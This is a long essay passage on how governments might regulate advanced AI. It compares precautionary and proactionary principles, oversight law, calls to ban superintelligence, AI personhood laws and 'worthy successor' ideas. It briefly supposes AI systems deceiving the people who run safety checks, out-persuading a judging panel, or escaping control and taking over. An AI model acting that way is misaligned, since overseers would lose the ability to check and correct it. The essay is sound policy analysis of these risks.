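In the arithmetic of delay, human extinction is a very large loss that a large enough gain could outweigh. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, thought nobody was entitled to risk extinction for such a gain. He also tried harder than most defenders of the Preserving view to turn that view into a rule governments could follow.

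### Jonas and the worse forecast

Traditional moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, mostly concern people who are alive at the same time. They rest on the assumption that there will always be people. Jonas (1973) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that this assumption was no longer safe, because one generation could now ruin the conditions of life for all later ones. He proposed that people should act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

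Jonas saw that this duty doesn't follow from Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether someone could consistently want everyone to act as she does. A generation that chose its own enjoyment over having successors would be selfish, but it wouldn't contradict itself. So the duty needs another foundation. Jonas thought it would have to be metaphysical, and he admitted that he was stuck looking for one. Most people will accept the duty anyway, but someone like Shiller, who would let humanity end for the sake of better minds, can consistently reject it.

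Jonas meant his rule for public policy, since hardly any private choice could end humanity. He doubted that elected governments would follow it well, because they answer to people already alive and "the unborn are powerless".

Hans Jonas's later book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984) adds a rule for acting under uncertainty. According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), Jonas wanted people to give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" because he thought the stakes were enormous and our power to act had outgrown our power to predict. He also thought that frightening forecasts teach people what they value. A father who is horrified by a story about children raised entirely by machines may learn something about what he wants to protect.

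Many such forecasts of disaster turn out wrong. *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's reply that people make these prophecies to prevent the disaster, so it is unjust to mock the prophets when it doesn't happen. This defense is fair to the engineers who warned about the millennium bug and then spent years repairing software, but it doesn't excuse a prophet whom everybody ignored and who was mistaken.

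Dinneen notes that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds relatively strong support for a principle of precaution in international law, but adds that its exact meaning and the obligations it places on states are unclear. Under the Rio wording, a government couldn't refuse to inspect AI laboratories just because scientists disagree about the danger, whereas under Jonas's wording it might have to close them until someone had ruled the danger out.

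### Where Jonas's rule forbids too much

Taken literally, the priority of the worse forecast resembles a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Let *V*(*a*, *w*) be how good the result of action *a* would be if the world turned out to be in state *w*. Maximin recommends the action with the best worst case:

max over *a* of [ min over *w* of *V*(*a*, *w*) ].

This formula leaves out probabilities, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction counts as much as an even chance. Governments would have to stop research on dangerous viruses, because a laboratory strain might kill everyone, but also continue it, because a natural strain might kill everyone if nobody had studied how to stop it. When every option could lead to extinction, the options tie and the rule gives no way to choose between them. AI may be such a case, since a superintelligence could destroy humanity but also protect it from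 some other disaster.

The rule needs to be narrower. A government could give priority to the worse forecast only when someone can explain how the disaster would come about, when nobody could undo it, and when refusing to act doesn't carry a similar danger. A program that reads X-rays doesn't meet these conditions, but superintelligence plausibly does, though people will argue about the last one.

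Jonas also forbade anyone to gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". The ban on gambling with existence rules out very little that most people want to do. But if the human essence includes a limited lifespan and an unaltered brain, the rule would forbid much of what transhumanists hope for.

Jonas had doubts about abolishing ageing. He pointed out that if people live longer, the population will grow unless fewer children are born. A stable population of 8 billion in which everyone lives to 80 has 100 million births a year, and a quarter of its members are under 20. If everyone lived to 1,000, there would be 8 million births a year and only 2 per cent would be under 20. Jonas feared a world with hardly any newcomers to see it "for the first time and with new eyes". This is a better argument for mortality than most, because it concerns what a society would lose even if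 every long-lived person were happy. But Jonas said he was only raising a problem that no earlier generation had to face, not making a value judgement. A lifespan of 150 would still leave about 53 million births a year, so the argument doesn't count much against moderate life extension.

Critics have also called Jonas an authoritarian, because he considered whether a benign tyranny, or even a noble lie, might be necessary to avert an ecological disaster. Dinneen answers that these suggestions were frightening forecasts, which Jonas hoped would persuade people to change willingly while they still could. That may well be what he meant, but a government that could ban anything it forecast to be disastrous would have a reason to forecast disasters. The people who judge the danger should therefore be independent of those who would gain power from a ban.

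### Human oversight in European law

The measures governments and campaigners have proposed since then all limit AI. Some protect human survival, some protect human control, and a few might protect limits of the human condition.

Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes the aim of promoting "human-centric" AI. That phrase has little effect by itself, but Article 14 sets specific rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can't do, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

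This oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026, but European lawmakers postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties, including this one, now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Article 14 preserves human control over particular decisions, mainly to protect health, safety and rights. It does not regulate how long people live or what they do to their bodies. A company could use an AI system to design a brain implant and still comply fully with the oversight duty.

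Oversight may also weaken the skills it depends on. Guest quotes Ponomareva (1998), who writes that cosmonauts who only monitor an automatic system lose the skills they would need to take over when it fails. Similarly, a radiologist who has approved a machine's readings for ten years may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong. Hospitals that wanted real oversight would have to let her keep reading some scans without help, even if the machine read them better.

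### Leo XIV on slowing and disarming AI

Article 14 leaves companies and governments to decide what a system is for. Leo XIV thinks this brings in human judgement too late. In paragraphs 104 to 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he argues that AI is not morally neutral, because every system involves choices about what to measure and ignore. If a welfare office uses a program that cuts off people's benefits without a chance of appeal, the program is unjust however carefully the staff use it. He wants someone to be answerable at every stage, from design to use, so that people can challenge a decision and get a remedy.

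Leo also defends prudence and "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". Adoption is different from development, since a school could wait five years to use an AI tutor while laboratories kept improving it. He adds that appeals to ethics aren't enough without strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do their job.

Leo's most interesting claim is about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. He argues that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". If a billion people consulted an assistant trained by one company about marriage, money and politics, the company's moral opinions would influence their lives without anyone having debated them, even if the advice was usually good. Many AI safety researchers worry mainly about whether humans can control AI at all, whereas Leo also asks which humans will control it.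 He wants communities to help set the standards as well as check compliance later, and he wants people to manage data as a shared good.

Finally, Leo calls for people to "disarm" AI. He means ending the race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, in business as well as war, and rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. The idea is attractive but hard to turn into a rule, because he doesn't identify anything inspectors could count, as they count warheads under arms treaties.

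O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, come closer to a rule by recommending caps on the resources that AI may use. They are economists and environmental researchers who want rich countries to stop pursuing growth for its own sake, and like Leo they would treat AI as a commons. Without a cap, a more efficient data centre may lead companies to run so much more AI that total energy use rises. They also prefer tools that help people act for themselves to agents that act in people's place. They base these proposals on the planet's limits rather than on any value in human frailty.

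These seven paragraphs of the encyclical don't rely on human frailty either. Leo turns to finitude only later in the chapter. Here he defends human control, shared among many people. A transhumanist who distrusted large companies could agree with all of it.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a much stricter proposal (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence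 as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are partly right, because the statement would prohibit superintelligence at once but allow scientists and the public to end the prohibition later.

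The two conditions also let people with different motives sign the same text. The scientific condition concerns safety and control, so it mainly protects human survival and authority. The public condition leaves room for other objections. A voter could withhold her support because she thinks machines should never surpass people, even if every scientist assured her they were safe. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, warned that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity", which sounds like more than a worry about accidents. People who share her concern might still oppose superintelligence after Russell's demands had been met.

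Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had already made a more detailed proposal in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and he wants governments to prevent this by capping the computing power developers may use. Strict legal liability would discourage developers from coming close to that combination. Systems that lacked at least one of the three properties would still be allowed, such as a program that designed drugs brilliantly but could do nothing else.

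Aguirre's proposal protects human survival and control but explicitly keeps AI tools for science and medicine, so it could permit research that might extend human life far beyond its present length. Its weak point is the line between a tool and an agent, because a programmer can sometimes make a question-answering system act as an agent by feeding each answer back in as the next instruction. A cap on computing power avoids some of this difficulty because inspectors can measure how much is used, but the cap would need revising as developers learned to build more capable systems with less computing power.

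By 2026 a similar idea had support inside the industry. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work within AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally, according to ANI's report that month. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. There has so far been more progress on inspection than on any agreement about pace.

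Amodei does not want to keep people within their present limits. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he speculated that AI might help double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He wants to reach that kind of future more slowly, but Jonas would have found the future itself troubling.

### What opinion polls can show

If a prohibition should last until the public accepts superintelligence, we need to know what the public thinks. The most relevant survey is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Hardin's summary, 64 per cent said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the present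 course of unregulated development.

The survey doesn't support the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Someone who didn't choose the present course may want a different kind of race or have no opinion. The institute also campaigns for the policies it asked about, which is a reason to compare its results with another poll.

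The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested how much poll answers depend on the choices pollsters offer. It presented 1,007 likely voters with pairs of policies, including a ban on more powerful systems that was worded identically each time.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
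| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

Support for the same ban was 21 per cent in one pairing and 63 per cent in another, so reporting either figure as the share of voters who want a ban would be misleading. Together, the results suggest that most people want some safeguards and would accept a ban if the only alternative were nothing. The AI Policy Institute's fuller account, *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), explains that the voters came from online panels that people choose to join. The stated margin of error, 4.2 points, doesn't account for how these volunteers may differ from everyone else.

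People may also support a policy without expecting it to work. In the 2025 survey, half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and very few thought it would never arrive (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

Neither poll shows that the public holds the Preserving view, because someone who opposes superintelligence until it is safe may or may not want it afterwards. Pollsters could ask whether companies should build it if scientists agreed it was safe. People who still said no might value human limits or human authority for their own sake. Their answers wouldn't show that they were right, but a government that wanted public consent would need to know how many there were.

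### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states deny legal personhood to AI, a rule that would still apply even if AI became safe. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Utah's law also bars its government from recognizing bodies of water, plants, animals and the weather as persons.

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. If AI systems could do these things in their own name, they might gradually acquire wealth and influence that no human could take back. The laws that deny AI systems legal personhood therefore protect human control. They also come closer than most measures to protecting it as a goal in itself, because they make no exception for a system that is safe, wise or conscious.

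Rules that deny AI systems legal personhood and the right to own property protect human control less than they seem to. A company is already a legal person, and its human directors could follow an AI system's advice on every decision. The system would then control the company's money without owning any of it. A state that wanted to prevent this would also have to regulate how companies make decisions.

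Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood raise a moral difficulty, since a conscious AI system might deserve protection. But a state can protect a being without making it a legal person. Laws against cruelty protect dogs, for example, though dogs can't make contracts. A legislature could similarly forbid people to torment conscious machines without letting the machines own businesses.

### How little depends on finitude

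A transhumanist could support most of these measures, as the table shows.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Effect on human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| EU oversight duty | Control of particular decisions | Almost none |
| Leo XIV, paragraphs 104 to 110 | Control shared among many people | None directly |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Survival and control | Might delay some discoveries |
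| Aguirre's proposal | Survival and control | Allows medical tools |
| Amodei's pacing | Survival and control | Might delay some discoveries |
| Personhood laws | Legal authority of humans | Might exclude uploaded minds |
| Jonas on the human "essence" | Survival and perhaps finitude | Might forbid a great deal |

Uploading is an exception, because a law about machines can also limit this form of human enhancement. If a woman moved her mind to a computer, a Utah court might classify the result as AI, and she would then lose her house and her right to sue. Utah's legislators probably never considered this case.

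The value of finitude supports rules about care more strongly. If people need one another partly because they are frail, a government might require nursing homes to employ enough staff to keep residents company, even when a machine could monitor them more cheaply. Leo warns elsewhere in the encyclical that people who rely on simulated companionship may lose the desire for real relationships. A city could act on this by paying for visitors as well as devices. These rules would protect goods that depend on frailty for as long as people are frail, without making anybody stay mortal.

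A rule that protected finitude itself would have to restrict people, for instance by banning drugs that slow ageing. Those who value finitude most have usually been reluctant to enforce it. Jonas stopped short of proposing such a ban, and Leo welcomes medicine that relieves suffering, although his claim that nobody should surpass humanity could be read as support for a ban.

### Is "human-centred" too vague?

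A company can describe almost any product as human-centred. Even an app that keeps teenagers scrolling until three in the morning could be called that, because it closely tracks its users' behaviour and responds to it. Guest objects that all AI involves human beings, which makes the term seem even less meaningful.

The complaint about the phrase is right, but a good rule doesn't need the phrase. Guest herself offers a better test. She asks whether a technology enhances people's thinking, replaces it without affecting their skills, or displaces it so that they lose skills or never acquire them. She considers enhancement beneficial, replacement neutral and displacement harmful. The same product can fall into more than one of these categories, as when a calculator harms a child but saves an accountant time, so a regulator has to look at who uses a system and how it affects them, as well as how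 it works.

Oversight can be made specific in the same way. Suppose a clerk must approve 480 benefits decisions in an eight-hour day. With one minute for each, she will soon approve whatever the system recommends. The office could still truthfully claim that a human makes every decision. An inspector could check how much oversight she provides by timing her on each case and slipping in some recommendations known to be wrong to see how many she catches. If she catches almost none, the decisions are not under human control, even though she approves each one.

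Such tests won't settle every dispute, because people disagree about which skills are worth keeping, and losing some skills, such as using a slide rule, bothers hardly anyone. But the tests would make the disagreement specific enough for voters to take part in it.

### People who want to exceed the limits

A permanent limit also binds people who never agreed to it. Someone who wants to live for 500 years, or to join their mind to a machine, may feel imprisoned by limits that other people value.

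This is a strong objection to a ban on enhancement. Sorgner's test suggests that a state that restricts people's freedom should be able to name the other freedom it is protecting, and the wish to keep everyone mortal is not such a freedom. But the objection has less force against most of the measures considered here. The man can still try to live for 500 years under an oversight rule, a personhood law or a cap on the most general systems. Some of these measures may delay the discoveries he hopes for, but he can't reasonably demand that everyone else accept a risk of extinction so that he can be treated sooner. It is reasonable for him to ask that the measures last no longer than the danger does.

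Human control is a harder case, because some of its defenders do want it to be permanent. Suppose AI systems became far better than any parliament at preventing wars and famines, and a majority wanted to let them govern. A rule that kept the final decision with humans might then lead to more deaths. But people could still follow the systems' advice for as long as they liked, provided they kept the ability to stop. If they gave up that ability and the systems later changed for the worse, later generations would have no way to regain control.

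Jonas's concern for the unborn applies to permanent limits as well as to permanent surrender, because future people can't vote on whether humanity goes extinct or on a ban that we make impossible to repeal. A legislature could address both risks by letting most limits on AI expire after, say, ten years unless it renewed them. It could reserve its most durable protections for preventing choices that no later generation could reverse, such as permanently handing over power. Each generation could then loosen the limits it had outgrown, and anyone who wanted human beings to stay exactly as they are would have to persuade each generation again.

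## What rules follow if human limits are to be overcome?

Supporters of the Overcoming view disagree widely about how much risk everyone else should bear for goals such as living for centuries or linking minds to machines. Some would let a laboratory build almost anything unless a regulator could show that it was dangerous, while others would hold AI back worldwide until a machine deserved to take our place.

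### More's proactionary principle

More, whose idea of self-overcoming came partly from Nietzsche, also wrote the best-known rule for governments that want to encourage it. He drafted it in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he complains that supporters of precaution assume the worst about new technology but assume refusing it does no harm. He thinks a society that had always reasoned this way would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

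More's principle permits most innovation and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Regulators would have to make an open and expert assessment of costs and benefits, count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and treat natural dangers, such as infection, on the same basis as technological ones. They could consider restricting an activity only if the possible harm was both severe and reasonably likely. Any restriction would have to be proportionate, and regulators would have to set a date to review it. More also prefers compensating people for harm to forbidding the activity that might cause it.

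More's criticism of precaution works best against the Wingspread Declaration of January 1998, which calls for protective measures against any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio version mentions only cost-effective measures, so a government that follows it already has to consider what a restriction costs. Stirling (2016), a professor of science policy, complains that even academic writers on precaution often pay little attention to the form it takes in a particular setting. The same complaint could be made of More, who dismisses both versions.

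### Licensing a training run

Suppose a country requires a licence for any frontier training run, meaning one expected to produce a more capable AI system than any before it. When a company applies, the regulator can approve the run now or delay it for six months while outside experts look for a flaw that might let the system escape human control. Suppose also that the delay would lead to a million deaths because new medicines would arrive later, but that the experts would find and fix any fatal flaw. Optimists put the chance that an immediate run would kill everyone at 1 in 100,000, and pessimists put it at 1 in 100. These figures are imaginary, though the disagreement is realistic.

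With 8 billion people alive, the optimists' estimate implies 80,000 expected deaths from approving the run at once, and the pessimists' estimate implies 80 million. Delay saves more lives if the chance of catastrophe is above

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000,

which lies between the two estimates. Under the Wingspread rule, the company has to show that the run is safe. It can't, so it has to wait. Under More's rule, the regulator has to show that the run is too dangerous. She can't do that either, so the company goes ahead. They have the same evidence in both cases, and the burden of proof decides the result.

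More's principle looks less permissive further down his list, where he tells the regulator to prefer the measure with the highest expected value. Suppose she gives the pessimists a 1 in 80 chance of being right and otherwise trusts the optimists. Immediate approval would then lose about 1.08 million lives in expectation, slightly more than the delay would, so she should make the company wait. But More also wants known threats to take precedence over hypothetical ones, which favours approval, because people are dying of cancer and no superintelligence has yet killed anyone.

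He also gives priority to more certain threats over less certain ones, and to irreversible harms over temporary ones, without explaining what to do when these conflict. An AI catastrophe would be uncertain and irreversible, so a regulator could follow his list conscientiously and either prioritise it or not. More's list does clearly favour caution in one respect, because it lets regulators discount a harm only if people could adapt to it, which they might do with job losses but could not do with extinction.

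More himself tends to emphasize the harm of waiting. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by a self-declared transhumanist, More said in an online debate that January that AGI could help the many people who are dying of old age. He had argued similarly in an earlier essay on existential risk and existential opportunity. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that More seemed to leave humanity only two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. A six-month delay would be a third choice, and More's own principle allows for it.

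He is more persuasive about the dangers of regulation itself. Writing about nanotechnology, More (2006) warned that a global system of regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. He added that rules do little to stop terrorists, who won't submit their weapons for approval. This second point matters less for frontier AI, at least while training it requires data centres that use as much electricity as a city, because these are much harder to hide than a weapon that fits in a vial.

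### Fuller and the duty to innovate

In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, the social theorist Steve Fuller (2014) proposes making More's principle the default in legislation. He pictures humanity as an experienced gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably" and learns from each loss. Governments would encourage risk-taking, publicize its consequences and ensure that anyone harmed received adequate compensation.

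Fuller expects people to accept many changes that they first resist. Opponents of the car were right that it would pollute the air and isolate people from nature, but later generations still preferred it to the horse. However, people also adapt to restrictions, and hardly anyone misses leaded petrol. If a change killed everyone, there would be no later generation to accept it.

Fuller's later paper, *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation* (2018), treats innovation as a duty and argues that a society can be negligent if it fails to develop people's capacity to innovate. "Precipitatory governance" is his term for assuming that some harm will happen whatever anyone does, and planning to get the most good out of it. His model is the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who considered how to rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a quarter to a half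 of humanity. Fuller thinks a catastrophe can free survivors from old habits and institutions, and cites how well West Germany and Japan did after losing the Second World War.

West Germany and Japan rebuilt with help from countries that the war had not ruined, but a ruined planet would have no one outside to help it. Fuller admits that his hopes depend on most human knowledge surviving, but enough people would also have to survive to use it. His image of the gambler has the same implication, because a woman who bet her house, her savings and her life on one hand couldn't recover if she lost. So Fuller has good reason to let companies try things when people could recover from failure, but also to stop a training run that might kill everyone.

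An essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website criticizes Bostrom for treating existential risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. Its writer thinks a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. That may be true, but a regulator would still be very unlikely to license a training run they expected to kill half of humanity.

### A right over one's own body and mind

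Some transhumanists prefer to start from a right instead of weighing costs and benefits. In a lecture handout, Fuller's *Attitudes to Risk* equates transhumanism with "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body and mind. More used the term in the 1990s, and the researcher Anders Sandberg defended the idea at length in his essay "Morphological Freedom" (2001). His argument goes roughly like this:

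1. People have a right to live and to pursue happiness in their own way.
2. They can't exercise that right without control over their own bodies.
3. For some people, living as they choose requires changing their bodies or minds.
4. So people have a right to make such changes, and nobody may force changes on them.

On this view, a man may take a drug to slow his ageing or pay a surgeon to put a chip in his brain. Other people must leave him alone, but they don't have to pay for the drug or the surgery. The law must not stop him for his own good or make him accept an enhancement he doesn't want. Sandberg thought this last protection mattered for disabled people, whom others may pressure to become "normal".

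Morphological freedom, the right to change one's own body and mind or to refuse changes, does not extend to building a superintelligence. A company that trains one is making something that affects everyone, and other people have the same right. Its directors can't appeal to morphological freedom without recognizing that the people who object have it too.

In an article also called *The Proactionary Principle*, Fuller describes floating laboratories where vetted people could contract to take part in experiments too risky for ordinary institutions. He would require publication of all results, good or bad. This arrangement might suit a test of a new brain implant, because the volunteer would bear most of the danger. It would not suit a test of superintelligence, because the system might escape and harm billions of people who had not agreed to the risk.

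A defender might reply that an AI system can become part of its user. A woman who has relied on the same assistant for twenty years may depend on it for her memories, and losing it could feel like a brain injury. That is a good reason to let her keep the assistant, but it doesn't entitle her to run any system she likes, just as owning her hands doesn't entitle her to hurt someone with them.

Changes to one person's body can endanger other people. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, notes that some people see brain-computer interfaces as protection against superintelligence, but that they might also create new risks of misuse. If an implant let a man shut down a power grid by thinking about it, his neighbours could reasonably object even though he had altered only himself.

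Competition is a harder case. If most lawyers had memory implants, a lawyer who refused one might lose her clients, and her right to refuse would be worth less to her. But students who work hard also make it harder for their classmates to compete, without violating anyone's rights. A state could protect her by forbidding employers to demand implants while leaving other lawyers free to have them.

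### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research company Emerj, is willing to accept a future in which humans are no longer in charge, or perhaps no longer exist. He calls a posthuman intelligence a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* introduces the idea to a business audience. Faggella wants people to ask whether a successor is worthy before it takes over, whereas Sutton expects succession whether or not people agree to it.

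This gives him a reason to support regulation now. One of his essays is about a "Goldilocks Zone" of AGI governance, and another is about the international governance of AI. *AI Cooperation and Competition Between the US and China* continues Faggella's series of interviews on what such governance should achieve and how to carry it out. In a later episode, *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Stuart Russell compares the race between developers to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Russell wants governments to set red lines they can enforce.

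Until people can judge a successor's worth, Faggella's position would permit supervised research, require international coordination and forbid the release of a system that might take over before anyone knew what it was like. In the short term, this is close to what supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence want. Faggella and those supporters would disagree once a system was judged a worthy successor.

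Faggella has emphasized that a worthy successor should be conscious and should keep developing new abilities and forms. He calls the second trait autopoiesis, a term from biology for a system's ability to produce and maintain itself. Consciousness is a sensible minimum. The cosmologist Martin Rees seems to go further in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, another of Faggella's interviews. But many animals are conscious, and we don't think they should govern us. Endless development isn't a much better sign of worth, because an inventive empire can also be cruel.

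Greater abilities may not give a being higher moral standing. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether beings with far superior reason, or a far richer capacity for friendship and play, might matter more than humans do. He thinks people who base moral standing on such traits should probably state their views in egalitarian terms, which would weaken the inference that having more of a trait means mattering more. For example, a brilliant and cheerful woman doesn't have a stronger right to life than a dull and gloomy one. Even if she did matter more, that wouldn't give her a right to rule.

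Someone would also have to judge whether a system meets Faggella's criteria, and a company that had spent billions on it or a government that expected to benefit from it would want to find it worthy. An international panel might be more impartial, but it would have to recognize consciousness in a machine, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. If nobody ever develops a reliable test, waiting for one would amount to a permanent ban. The system could also be better at persuading the panel than the panel was at questioning it.

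A contributor to Forethought, a research group, discusses handing the future to AI systems that would revise their values through careful philosophy. He argues that locking in something close to current human values would probably lose almost all the value that the future could contain. He also considers the worry that these systems might discover moral truths that seem strange and bad to us. In that case, a human panel choosing a successor might reject the best one and pick one that confirmed its prejudices. People who doubt their present values have more reason to want a successor with different values, but they have no obvious way to choose one.

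### Defensive acceleration and humanist superintelligence

Some people in the technology industry want AI to remove many human limits while people stay in charge. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023). He cares more about the direction of progress than its speed. He wants developers to avoid concentrating power and to focus on technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as vaccines, secure software and tools for checking claims.

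Buterin treats superintelligence as a special danger because it could displace humans as the most capable beings on Earth. He worries that even kind machines might keep us as we keep pets, and hopes people can remain important by linking their minds more closely with computers. In a follow-up essay from January 2025, he recommended making those who develop, deploy and use AI legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he would consider chips that stop working unless international bodies regularly renew their permission. Withholding permission could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

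d/acc permits rapid work on defensive technology, requires people to answer for the harm they cause and might temporarily forbid the largest training runs. Its main difficulty is that some dangers may have no defence. Nielsen writes of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people had built. His extreme example, which he finds implausible, is an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth. He takes tiny self-replicating machines more seriously. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to avoid the research that leads to it.

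Defensive research is also hard to separate from offensive research. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". A laboratory that studies how a virus evades vaccines may learn both how to protect people and how to make the virus worse.

In the debate that Mindplex reports, several speakers defended a "Swiss cheese" approach, which uses many imperfect safeguards so that each can catch some of what the others miss. If four safeguards each miss one dangerous system in ten, and they fail independently, only one dangerous system in 10,000 gets past all four. But a system that could deceive the people running every safeguard might get past all four almost as easily as one. Yudkowsky wanted much stronger protection and proposed a treaty under which the United States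 and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules, even at the risk of a conventional war. Buterin's chips look moderate by comparison, though they too would need rival governments to cooperate.

In his essay "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, instead proposes AI systems that far exceed human experts on particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or producing clean energy, and always remain under human control. His approach would permit a superhuman AI doctor, require its developers to keep it safe for as long as anyone uses it, and forbid an open-ended system that acts with few limits.

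Like Bostrom, Suleyman therefore wants to loosen some human limits and preserve human control. But he was describing what his company intended to build, and a competitor could ignore him. Obedience may not be enough either. Nielsen thinks the most important question about a superintelligence is how much power it gives its user or itself. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage for a dictator or a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to develop weapons to kill nearly everyone. So we would also need rules about who could give orders to a humanist superintelligence.

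### The American refusal to slow AI

The US government also opposes slowing AI, but its stated reasons have little to do with exceeding human limits. In late September 2026, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press and CBS News reported. His executive order of January 2025 made American dominance in AI a goal for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". In its July 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race", the administration promised that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it.

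These arguments are mainly about competition and growth. If China verifiably stopped building more powerful systems, the case for racing would be much weaker, but More would still want the cures and Faggella would still want a worthy successor. Vice-President JD Vance even told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would never replace human beings. His statement resembled Leo XIV's, but Vance was making a prediction, while Leo was stating a duty.

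Many people who build AI want at least the option of slowing down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter calling for that option in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A government that refuses to create the option goes further in opposing restrictions than More, who would let regulators restrict a technology once they had made the case for doing so.

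The table applies each position to the company that wants to start its training run without a six-month delay.

| Position | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Wingspread rule | Delay the run until the company shows it is safe |
| More's principle | Allow the run unless the regulator can justify a delay |
| Fuller's gambler | Allow it if people could recover from failure |
| Morphological freedom | No answer, because the run is not a change to oneself |
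| Worthy successor | Delay it if the system might take over before anyone can judge it |
| d/acc | Allow it with liability, and keep a way to stop it |
| Humanist superintelligence | Allow a bounded system but not an open-ended one |
| US government in 2026 | Oppose the delay |

### People who never agreed

People who reject these changes would still have to live with them. A community can keep using horses in a country full of cars, but it couldn't opt out of a world governed by superintelligent machines. Those who decide may also bear less of the danger than everyone else. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) make this point about pollution in *Knowing and acting*. Companies profit from acting early without bearing the full burden of contamination, while people worried about their water would prefer to wait for better evidence.

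Defenders of rapid change can reply that refusing it also imposes a future on others, including old and sick people who would gladly accept the risks of AI. Fuller argues that the harm a restriction prevents is as speculative as the harm it causes, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise, yet people tend to find the prevented harm more real. The writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog The Technium that inaction also does harm, some of which appears only later. They are right that leaving things as they are is also a choice.

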